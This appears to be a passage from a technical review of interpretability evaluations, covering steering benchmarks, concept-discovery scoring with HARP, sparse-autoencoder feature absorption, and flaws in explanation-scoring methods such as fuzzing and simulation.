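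Yang and colleagues also steered the models on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They report retention, the average overall gain in these four languages divided by the gain in English. Prompting kept its whole effect on Gemma-2-2B and 95% on Gemma-2-9B. Difference-in-means kept 46% on the 2B model and 88% on the 9B model, while HyperSteer kept 57% and 76%.

The concept usually still appears in the other languages, but the answers get worse, and a benchmark that graded only the concept would not detect most of the decline. On the smaller model, 11 of 13 methods lost more on the instruction rating than in English, and nine lost more on fluency.

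The amount of training data can also change the ranking. With 144 examples per concept, A-PSR beats prompting on the overall score for Gemma-2-9B (a gain of 1.18 against 1.03). With 24 examples, it loses, 0.91 to 1.06. The two tests also differ in how the model picks its next token and in which concepts they use, so the number of examples may not explain the whole reversal. Still, A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more data to approach their full effect, whereas difference-in-means kept much of its smaller effect with a few examples.

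### The best layer and strength vary by concept

A poor choice of layer can hurt a steering method that acts at one layer more than one that acts at all layers. SteerScope applies all its single-layer methods at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one, so differences in results between the two models may partly be due to relative depth. S-PSR's overall gain in English is 0.32 on the smaller model and 0.93 on the larger one. The gain for A-PSR, which acts at all layers, changes much less, from 0.95 to 1.18.

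Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that many apparent failures of steering are failures to find the right setting. They tested rank-1 steering, which adds a single vector at a single layer, on 20 concepts in models from 2 to 70 billion parameters. The concepts included an apathetic tone and a habit of describing everything as a recipe. A wide range of layers and strengths worked for some concepts, but for others a small change to either ruined the result.

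Researchers can predict which layers are promising before steering. For each concept, GPT-5 writes five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions, which gives 500 differences between activations at each layer. Robertson and colleagues measure how closely these differences agree in direction at the last token of the prompt. An automatic search over all layers needed 13.7 trials on average to come within 5% of the best score it found in 50 trials. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut this to 8.2, with almost no change in the best score. The restriction noticeably lowered the score in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case.

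Some concepts are hard to steer even with a good search. The five prompt pairs may give similar directions for one question but quite different ones for the next, so their average fits neither question. Robertson and colleagues call the ratio of agreement within questions to overall agreement the concept's granularity. Its correlation with the best steering score is −0.46, which is moderate and based on only 20 concepts.

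Output alignment also affects how well steering works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a measure called linear accessibility to predict how well a concept will steer. Across five models, a concept's highest linear accessibility correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect steering achieved. Some concepts were present in earlier activations but not aligned with the output, and steering towards them worked only at late layers, such as layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. AxBench tested that model at layers 10 and 20 and would presumably have recorded such concepts as failures.

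A ranking of steering methods at one layer may not hold at another. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 beat LoRA at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B but fell far behind it at layer 31. Testing at a fixed layer is fair for users who lack the resources to search across layers, but it is a poor test of whether a model has any usable direction for a concept.

### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline because developers trained the model to follow instructions. They call steering with features "controlled damage" and for that reason expect it to be less useful in production.

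Users can reply that they need a method that works and that why it works is irrelevant. Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept this argument. SteerScope counts a wider range of side effects, which makes prompting even harder to outperform.

The objection is stronger for tests of causal effect, because doing worse than a prompt isn't evidence that a feature has no effect. Such tests should compare steering with the feature to an unsteered model or to steering with a random direction. In SteerScope, SAE features pass this test only narrowly, with an overall gain of 0.08 against 0.03 for the random control.

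Gemma's training to follow instructions also can't explain why SAEs score lower than other vectors. Gemma has been trained no more on difference-in-means vectors than on SAE decoder vectors, yet difference-in-means scores higher in both AxBench and SteerScope. A-PSR, the strongest activation method, learns from the same written instructions that Yang and colleagues use for prompting, so it also benefits from the model's training to follow them.

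Yang and colleagues consider adjustable strength an advantage of steering, since a fixed prompt gives only one balance between concept and damage. But rewording the prompt can shift that balance. Their second prompting method bluntly tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the concept gain from 1.08 to 1.45 and the instruction loss from 0.04 to 0.51. Testing a series of prompts that ask for more or less of the concept would produce a trade-off curve for prompting too. Running the same comparison on base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, would show how much of prompting's lead comes from that training.

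## How is the coverage of discovered concepts measured?

Detection and steering tests start from a concept that has already been named. A researcher who doesn't know what to look for in an activation needs a method that can list the concepts. *Position* separates acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones, and argues that the negative results for SAEs concern the first task. Difference-in-means and linear probes need labelled examples of a concept, so they can't produce a list on their own. A discovery test therefore has to grade a list, which may include wrong concepts, repeat some or leave others out.

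### How HARP searches for concepts

HARP, Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, gets around this limit by searching its database for examples. Before comparing an unknown activation $a$ with the stored ones, it subtracts the database's average activation and ignores the ten directions along which activations vary most, because otherwise many searches would return the same common patterns. The agent reads the snippets for about ten matches at a time. If the matches are mostly commas and articles, it searches again with such tokens filtered out.

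Suppose most of the snippets are about coal mining. The agent computes the difference-in-means between their activations and those of retrieved snippets that aren't about coal, removes this direction from $a$, and searches with the remainder. If the new snippets are still about coal, the direction has missed part of the concept. The agent then picks better examples, or replaces the single direction with the three to five main directions found in 15 to 25 coal activations. Once the results no longer include coal, the agent looks for the next theme.

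HARP always removes all the accepted directions together from the original activation. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, and assuming none is a combination of the others, the remainder is

$$r = a - D(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top a$$

The directions for two concepts, such as coal and railways, may overlap, and subtracting the component of $a$ along each would then remove the shared part twice. The formula instead subtracts the combination of directions closest to $a$.

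The second search tests whether the direction accounts for the theme in the snippets, but not whether the name is right. If the agent had called the same direction "heavy industry", the same snippets would have disappeared. The agent must also return exactly the number of concepts requested, so if it can't remove a theme, it is told to keep the best version and move on.

### Coverage, importance and redundancy

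Balasubramanian and Feizi tested discovery on 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress and 200 passages from Wikipedia. They averaged the activations over each text and used each method to identify five concepts from that one vector.

To get a list from the SAE, they encode the averaged activation and rank the active features by $c \log(1/f)$, where $c$ is the feature's value and $f$ is the share of tokens on which it is normally active. At equal values, a feature active on one token in 10,000 gets four times the weight of a feature active on one in ten. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, then writes the list from the labels of the top features. They get the activation oracle's list by asking it which concepts are present.

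An LM grader compares each list of concepts with the passage and with a set of concepts written by people. To measure importance, the grader rates each concept in the list separately. It rates a concept against the passage on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it would fit most documents of the same kind, and 5 means it captures the main idea and would fit hardly any other document. It rates a concept against the human-written ones as 1 if it is at least partly related to any of them and 0 otherwise.

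Coverage is a rating of the whole list. A list compared with the passage gets 3 out of 5 if it captures about half of the important specific concepts and 5 if it captures all of them. Generic concepts don't count toward the score, and there is no penalty for wrong guesses. A list compared with the human concepts gets 1 if it covers all of them, 0.5 if it covers some and 0 if it covers none.

Redundancy measures repetition. GPT-5 nano marks each guess that means nearly the same as an earlier one or falls entirely within it. If it marks $|R|$ of $n$ guesses, the score is

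$$\text{redundancy} = \frac{|R|}{n-1}$$

The denominator is $n-1$ because the first guess can't repeat anything. Marked guesses also count as zero importance in the average, so a method gets credit for each theme only once.

### Five guesses for one bill

Suppose a bill gives tax credits for fishing boats that carry new safety equipment and pays for harbour repairs. People have listed four concepts for it: fisheries, tax credits, safety at sea and harbours. A method returns the five guesses below.

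| Guess | Repeats an earlier guess? | Importance, passage (0–5) | Importance, human list (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries | No | 4 | 1 |
| Fishing | Yes | 4, set to 0 | 1, set to 0 |
| Tax credits | No | 4 | 1 |
| Government | No | 1 | 1 |
| Aircraft | No | 0 | 0 |
| Score for the list | 1/4 = 0.25 | 9/5 = 1.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The list captures two of the four concepts on the human list, so its coverage as a simple share is 0.5. Its grade against the human list is also 0.5, and its passage-based grade would be about 3 out of 5.

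If the method had guessed "harbours" instead of "fishing", redundancy would fall to zero, the average importance against the passage would rise to 2.6, and the simple share would rise to 0.75. But the grade against the human list would stay at 0.5, because that scale has only one value between none and all.

"Government" has the opposite effect. Under the passage-based instructions, it gets an importance of 1 and no coverage credit. Against the human list, it can get the same importance as "fisheries", because each only needs to be related to a reference. A lenient grader might also count "government" as covering both harbours and safety at sea, which would raise the coverage grade from 0.5 to 1. The vaguest correct guess could then improve this score more than a precise one.

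### HARP's lead over the baselines

HARP's coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the baselines. A ratio doesn't show how complete the lists are, since 1.9 times a score of 1 is less than half the maximum of 5. The oracle's redundancy was 24–31%, or about one duplicate in each list of five.

Those duplicates hurt the oracle partly because the test fixes the list at five concepts. A user could instead ask for ten, delete the repeats and keep the first five. HARP is much less likely to repeat itself, because it removes each theme before looking for the next. The fixed length also doesn't suit every passage. If a passage has two themes, every method has to add three weaker guesses, and if it has twelve, even a perfect method can cover only five. Plotting coverage against list length would show whether the oracle lacks information or only loses places to duplicates.

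The SAE has a different disadvantage. A concept found on only one token of a 200-token passage has 1/200 of its usual strength in the average activation. The SAE sets feature values below a threshold to zero, so it may drop the concept even if the feature was strongly active on that token. Running the SAE on every token and then combining the feature values would avoid this. An averaged vector is unusual for HARP too, because its database holds activations from single tokens, but its search has no such threshold.

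HARP's database originally came from a general collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. After HARP did poorly on the bills, Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents. They count this flexibility as an advantage, and it is one for users, because retraining an SAE or an oracle takes far more resources than adding documents. But the comparison favours HARP, because they adapted it to the test after seeing it struggle and left the baselines unchanged. Scores on a fresh set of bills, with and without the legal documents, would show how much those documents contributed. If the documents include bills, the researchers would also need to check for near-copies of the test bills, because members of Congress often reintroduce old bills with few changes.

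The prompts may also have influenced the result. HARP's agent receives examples of suitable concepts, including "Law and Crime", "Warfare" and "Castles", which help it guess the references' level of detail. The grader receives examples of concepts too generic for a high score. Two of them, "phrases related to legal definitions" and "references to legislative actions", are worded like automatic SAE labels. Such labels are vague enough to deserve a low score, but if the researchers chose these examples after reading the SAE's lists, the grader's instructions cover one method's typical faults more than the others'.

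Ranking the methods against one another avoids the need for a fixed scale. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), three language models rank the lists of concepts that three methods find for a text by how well each list fits the prediction of the model being studied. The test covers 600 cases, and the order of the lists is shuffled each time. This ranking can identify the best of the three lists, but it can't reveal a concept that all three miss.

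### Coverage of a text and coverage of a model

A human reference list is incomplete. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same collections of bills and Wikipedia articles and gives examples of their topic labels, such as "Macroeconomics: Tax Code". Such a label classifies a document but doesn't list everything in it. If the fishing bill had only that label, "tax credits" would count as correct and "harbours" would count as a mistake. Grading against the passage reduces this problem but leaves the choice of important concepts to the grader.

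A larger set of concept labels could name many more of a bill's concepts than a single topic does. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, found no suitable concept library for modern training data, so they built one called Atlas. They extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to label new text with them. Such labels would still miss concepts that were rare or absent in the documents used to build the library.

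A complete list of the concepts in a passage still wouldn't be a list of what the model represents. The model may represent some of the bill's concepts weakly or not at all, and a method then loses points for correctly leaving them out. A language model that reads the bill could name fisheries, tax credits and harbours without seeing any activation, and would probably outscore HARP. HARP doesn't have the passage, so its score shows that the averaged activation contains enough information to find texts on similar subjects.

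The opposite error is worse for anyone hoping to learn something new. Suppose the model represents a suspicion that it is being tested, and a method lists this as a concept. The bill doesn't mention testing, so the instructions require an importance of 0, and the test would penalize the method for finding something that a reader couldn't learn from the text.

Two controls would make coverage scores easier to interpret. The first is to grade the list for one bill against a different bill, which would show how much credit a method can earn with guesses that suit any bill. The second is to have a language model read the passage and write its own list, then grade that list, which would show how well a method could do from the text alone.

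Balasubramanian and Feizi also ran a test in which the answer isn't in the text. They took an activation from prompts such as "Hint me" in 20 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word. The oracle found the secret word or a closely related one in 80% of cases, HARP in 73% and the SAE in 51%. HARP beat the oracle on passages but not on this test, though the oracle's training on questions about a model's hidden instructions may have helped it.

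### Matching concepts across a dataset

Movva and colleagues test concept discovery over a whole dataset instead of one passage at a time. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts that predict an outcome, such as whether readers click on a headline. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts, and picks the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then describes each feature. The method doesn't examine a language model's activations while it runs, so the results are about the texts.

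To create a test with known answers, the researchers mark a bill as positive if it belongs to any of the five most common topics. Each method receives only the bills and these yes-or-no labels, and has to recover the five topics. The researchers ask for exactly five concepts, so the method doesn't have to determine how many there are.

GPT-4o mini then marks which of 2,000 unseen texts express each proposed concept. An algorithm pairs proposals with topics one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation between these marks and the topic labels. For each pair, the researchers compute an F1 score, and GPT-4o also judges whether the two descriptions are the same (1), related (0.5) or distinct (0).

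One-to-one pairing prevents duplicate guesses from both getting credit for the same topic, and F1 penalizes vague guesses. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 bills are about the tax code, and GPT-4o mini marks all 2,000 as being about "government". For the tax code topic, this guess has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.05, so its F1 is about 0.10. A grader that compares only the descriptions might rate the two as related and give a score of 0.5.

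The two measures can also rank methods differently. On the bills, HypotheSAEs had a slightly higher F1 than BERTopic, a method that groups similar texts into topics (0.67 against 0.65). But BERTopic's descriptions were closer to the human ones (0.88 against 0.78). On Wikipedia, HypotheSAEs scored higher on both measures. It matched two of five topics exactly and was too broad or too narrow on the other three. For example, it proposed highways in New York State when the topic was roads in the Northeast. BERTopic produced several concepts about state highways and missed the topic of battles entirely.

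On real datasets without a reference list, Movva and colleagues count how many of 20 proposed concepts are statistically significant predictors of the outcome in a regression that includes all 20. Duplicates tend to fail this test, because a concept that marks nearly the same texts as another adds little predictive information. Over three datasets, 45 of HypotheSAEs' 60 concepts passed, compared with at most 24 for any other method. The count can include useful concepts that a reference list would have missed. It also rises with the number of texts, because smaller effects become significant in larger samples, so counts aren't comparable between datasets.

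### Concepts missing from an SAE's dictionary

A list of concepts may be incomplete because the SAE's dictionary lacks a suitable feature, or because the feature exists but is inactive. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the second problem using the task of naming a word's first letter, where answers are easy to check. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. The feature was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read its first letter from the activation.

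A feature specific to "short" was active instead. Its decoder vector pointed only slightly towards the probe's direction for S, but its value was about five times the S feature's usual value, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Deleting this feature affected the model's answer far more than deleting any other. Once the researchers removed the part of its vector along the probe's direction, deleting it had no significant effect. The "short" feature was evidently representing the letter in place of the S feature, an effect the researchers call feature absorption.

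The penalty on active features favors this arrangement during training. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $d$ the direction for everything else about "short". Suppose they are perpendicular unit vectors and the activation is $s + d$. Separate features for $s$ and $d$ would each have a value of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature with the decoder vector $(s+d)/\sqrt{2}$ would have a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second uses fewer features and has a lower total. In a small artificial example with four known features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another.

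Chanin and colleagues look for tokens on which the probe correctly identifies the letter but all the main features for that letter are inactive. They count a case as absorption if one other feature points at least slightly along the probe's direction and affects the model's answer much more than any other feature does. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe gets right. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher for SAEs with more features in the dictionary or fewer active per token. The count misses cases in which several features together represent the letter in place of the main ones, or in which the main feature is only weakly active. *SAEBench* extends the measure to include such cases and to work at every layer.

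Absorption could lower an SAE's score in a discovery test. If a feature for fishing subsidies absorbs the more general concept of tax credits, the SAE's list may omit "tax credits" even though the activation contains it. Human topic labels tend to be general, so they may be the concepts SAEs are most likely to omit this way. The absorption rate has an advantage over HARP's test because it compares the SAE with a probe on the activations rather than with the text. But a probe needs a named concept and labelled examples, so the measure can't find a missing concept that nobody thought of.

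A feature can be inactive for reasons other than absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined Indonesian verbs with the prefixes "ber-" and "meN-" whose first letter the probe identified but the main feature missed. Absorption explained only 1 of 84 cases for one prefix and 6 of 243 for the other. The paper attributes the rest to the model weakly encoding the first letter of these words. It also found that about half of the tokens that activate the absorbing features start with another letter, so these features aren't simply narrower versions of the letter feature.

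Retraining an SAE can change which concepts it has features for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. They conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

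That figure may overstate the loss. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that features which reappear across training runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms in the text. Groups of these unstable features often span the same space in different runs, even when the individual features don't match. For example, two SAEs could each describe the same plane with a pair of perpendicular directions, with one pair rotated 45 degrees from the other. No direction in one pair would closely match any in the other, but both pairs would span the plane.

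With artificial data, researchers can count missing features directly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 features each. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. However, three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The directions they found were almost all among the most common. The rarest directions appeared only about three times in a million samples, so missing them hardly affected the reconstruction.

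When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none, so the task was possible at least in that setting. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect failures. In its model of SAEs, features that share dimensions with many others come out too small, and some vanish.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) also uses artificial data. It pairs SAE features one to one with true directions, then measures how well they align. It also reports uniqueness, the number of different true directions that are the best match for at least one SAE feature, divided by the number of SAE features. If 1,000 features have only 600 different best matches, uniqueness is 0.6. Uniqueness measures repetition rather than coverage, because an SAE with far fewer features than there are true directions could get a perfect score and still miss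 most of the directions.

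## Can a wrong explanation of a feature get a high score?

In explanation scoring, a language model called the scorer uses an explanation to predict where the feature is active. A wrong explanation can get a high score if the test texts leave out the cases it gets wrong, or if the scorer can find the right answers without the explanation.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023, when they had GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A neuron is a single unit inside the model. Like an SAE feature, it has one activation value on each token. In simulation, GPT-4 reads the explanation and a text, then predicts the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual values over all tokens in the test texts.

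Suppose a neuron's explanation is "days of the week", and its activations on the six words of "We meet on Tuesday at noon" are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0. If the scorer predicts 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, the correlation with the activations is 1, because correlation ignores scale. If the scorer also predicts 10 for "noon", the correlation falls to 0.63.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two scores that take less compute. For one of them, detection, the scorer reads whole texts and decides which activate the feature. If the explanation is about tight ends in American football, the scorer should answer yes for a sentence about the Patriots' tight end and no for one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*. In concept detection, by contrast, the labels describe the text rather than the feature.

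Fuzzing puts marks around some tokens in each text, and the scorer decides whether all of them fit the explanation. Marks around "tight end" would be right, but marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence about offensive line coaches would be wrong, even though the sentence is about football.

The usual measure for yes-or-no answers like these is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of positives accepted} + \text{share of negatives rejected})$$

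With 20 positive and 5 negative examples, a scorer that labels every example positive has 80% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters costs about $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation, $676 with fuzzing and $588 with detection. They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted the texts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The scores are therefore informative about quality, but the score for a single explanation can still be badly wrong.

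One such explanation says that a Gemma-2-9B feature responds to verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scores 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature is mostly active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because...". In fuzzing, the scorer can match a marked "is" to the explanation. The explanation is little help in detection, where no words are marked, because nearly every sentence contains such a verb. Fuzzing can therefore give a high score to an explanation that identifies the right kind of word but not the contexts where the feature is active.

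### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

An explanation can be half wrong and still get a perfect simulation score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues compute the score on ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the mistake lowers the score only if a random text contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%.

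Huang and colleagues then tested 300 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of neurons reach. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the words that fitted its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the tokens that activated the neuron. The mean F1 was 0.56. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in a test sentence.

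The explanations still did much better than chance, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that high-scoring explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. But someone who reads "days of the week" would expect the neuron to respond to Thursday. Among the 300 explanations, the simulation score didn't help identify the better ones (its correlation with F1 was −0.1), perhaps partly because all the scores were between 0.8 and 1.

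The choice of metric can hide the same kind of mistake. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical neuron that is active on pets and tests it on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Explanation | Share of active images that fit it | Share of fitting images that are active | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
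| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. Only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than every other explanation. A common way to check explanations is to show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the explanation fits. This measures only the first column, where "animal" scores as high as "pet".

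Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into two sanity checks. The missing labels test randomly removes half of the positive labels from a correct set, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test imitates one that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. ROC AUC failed, as did any metric computed on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, which is how researchers usually compute simulation scores.

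A wrong explanation can get a high AUC when the feature is rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 texts, and its explanation fits those 100 texts and 100 inactive ones. Half of the texts that fit the explanation are then false positives, and its F1 is 0.67. But the false positives are only 1% of the 9,900 inactive texts, so the balanced accuracy is about 0.995, and for yes-or-no predictions the AUC is the same. A detection test with 100 active and 100 random inactive texts would include about one of the false positives.

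Hard negatives would help here, as they do in concept detection. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking them from texts that activate a different feature with a similar decoder vector.

The score also depends on which positive examples the test uses. Paulo and colleagues had a language model explain the same feature twice. After reading only the texts with the highest activations, it described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. After reading texts from the whole range of activations, it added "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. A test using only the top texts would not have shown this difference. But explanations based on a wider range of texts aren't always better. For a feature about food, the explanation based on top texts scored 0.89, while the one based on the whole range was so vague that it scored 0.54.

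### Separating the ways an explanation can fail

A single number can't tell a researcher whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow, or whether the feature has any effect on the output. FADE, a framework that Puri and colleagues published in 2025, therefore reports four scores:

- Clarity measures whether texts written to fit the explanation activate the feature.
- Responsiveness measures whether the feature is more active on natural texts that fit the explanation than on others.
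- Purity measures whether the feature's highest activations occur only on texts that fit.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's value makes the concept appear in the model's output.

For the purity score described in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates natural texts 0, 1 or 2 for how well they fit the explanation. The score is the average precision, which is high when the texts that fit come first in a ranking by activation. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) computes all four FADE scores alongside detection and fuzzing, using 50 active and 50 random texts for every score except faithfulness.

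A feature that responds to any opening brace might have the explanation "references to JSON objects". This explanation should score high on clarity and responsiveness, because JSON is full of braces, but low on purity, because the feature is just as active on C and CSS. The explanation "days of the week" would have perfect purity but poor clarity for a feature that responds only to "Wednesday". The first explanation needs to be broader and the second narrower, but an average of the scores would not show this.

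### Scoring an explanation without reading it

In fuzzing, a grader can sometimes get the answer from the marks alone. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of an SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B did nearly all of the 1,001 runs, and a run typically has 20 active and 5 inactive texts.

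Answering yes whenever the middle token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models, which read the explanations, average 0.838. Neuronpedia's code cuts each active text down to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of cases this activation is on the middle (ninth) token, which is marked. For the inactive texts, the code picks random positions to mark but restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks are in the same places in every inactive text of a run, and almost never in the middle.

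A rule that only counts the marks does nearly as well, at 0.969. Its answer is no when a text has exactly the number of marks that inactive texts get. In active texts, the code marks tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. In inactive texts, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average active text, including weakly active ones, rounded up. Inactive texts therefore get 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9.

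Chen found similar cues in other data. Chen built new test items with the current version of Delphi, the software library that Paulo and colleagues released.

| Test items | Rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | Middle token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
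| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi | Token 25 of 32 has no mark | 0.978 | not tested |
| Delphi | Number of marks | 0.944 | not tested |

The Gemma texts are 127 tokens long and the strongest activation can be anywhere, so the middle token is a weak cue, but counting marks still works. These figures come from only 27 runs on 12 features. By default, delphi no longer centres its texts, but it always marks the 25th token of inactive texts and marks that token in only 4.3% of active ones. SAEBench avoids all these cues because it uses detection, which has no marks.

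Chen also found that 10 of delphi's 50 test texts for each feature are among those it shows to the model writing the explanation. This overlap could raise the score of an explanation that fits those texts but not others.

How well any such rule can do depends only on how different the marks are in the two kinds of text. Let $p_+$ be the probability that a rule says yes to an active text and $p_-$ the probability that it says yes to an inactive one. Its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_+ - p_-)$. The largest difference $p_+ - p_-$ that any rule based on the marks can achieve is called the total variation distance, or TV, so

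$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

For example, if the middle token has a mark in 98% of active texts and 2% of inactive ones, TV is at least 0.96 and a rule can score at least 0.98. If the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of text, TV is zero and every rule that uses only the marks scores exactly 0.5. A benchmark could make the distributions match by giving each inactive text the marks of a randomly chosen active text of the same length. Chen derives this solution but doesn't build or test such a dataset.

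### Sequence order in simulation data

Simulation uses texts without marks, but the way researchers choose the texts creates a different cue. For each neuron, OpenAI's 2023 data lists the five texts with the highest activations first, then random texts. Chen tested a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every other token. Over 400 neurons, the rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. The rule scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons.

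GPT-4 didn't see the order of the texts, so it can't have used this rule. But the result shows that a scorer can get a fairly high correlation just by recognising which texts activate a neuron, without knowing which tokens do. The correlation $r$ splits into a part within texts and a part between them:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

$r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between the tokens' predicted and actual activations after subtracting each text's average from both. $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' average predictions and their average activations, with longer texts counting more. $B$ is the share of the variance in activations that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions.

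If a scorer predicts the same value for every token in a text, $\hat B$ is 1 and the first term disappears. The score is then $r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B}$, which can't exceed $\sqrt{B}$. On the 400 neurons, $\sqrt{B}$ averages 0.288, which corresponds to only about 8% of the variance. A scorer given each text's average activation and nothing about individual tokens would still score much higher than GPT-4's 0.160.

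The split also changes how to interpret comparisons between scorers. Chen ran the same test with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers instead of writing text. Jev's score of 0.197 was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's, but 0.027 of that lead came from differences between texts and only 0.010 from picking out the right tokens. When Chen used rank correlation instead, Jev had no lead.

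### Do the language models use these cues?

A simple rule's high score shows that the data contain a cue, but not that language models follow it. To test whether they do, Chen looked at texts from the first 50 features in the SAE where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Each of three language models had only 16 such texts. Eleven were active texts with no mark on the middle token, and the models correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of them. The other five were inactive texts with a mark on the middle token, and all three models correctly rejected all five.

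The language models were more accurate on features where counting marks also worked well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The models may be using the count, or these features may be easier to explain.

Chen also checked whether the position cue changes which features score highest. Jev's simulation scores ranked 49 features in a broadly similar order on Neuronpedia's centred texts and on ordinary ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But this test could miss a moderate effect, because on artificial rankings it detected a problem only when the cue had a weight of about 0.6 or more.

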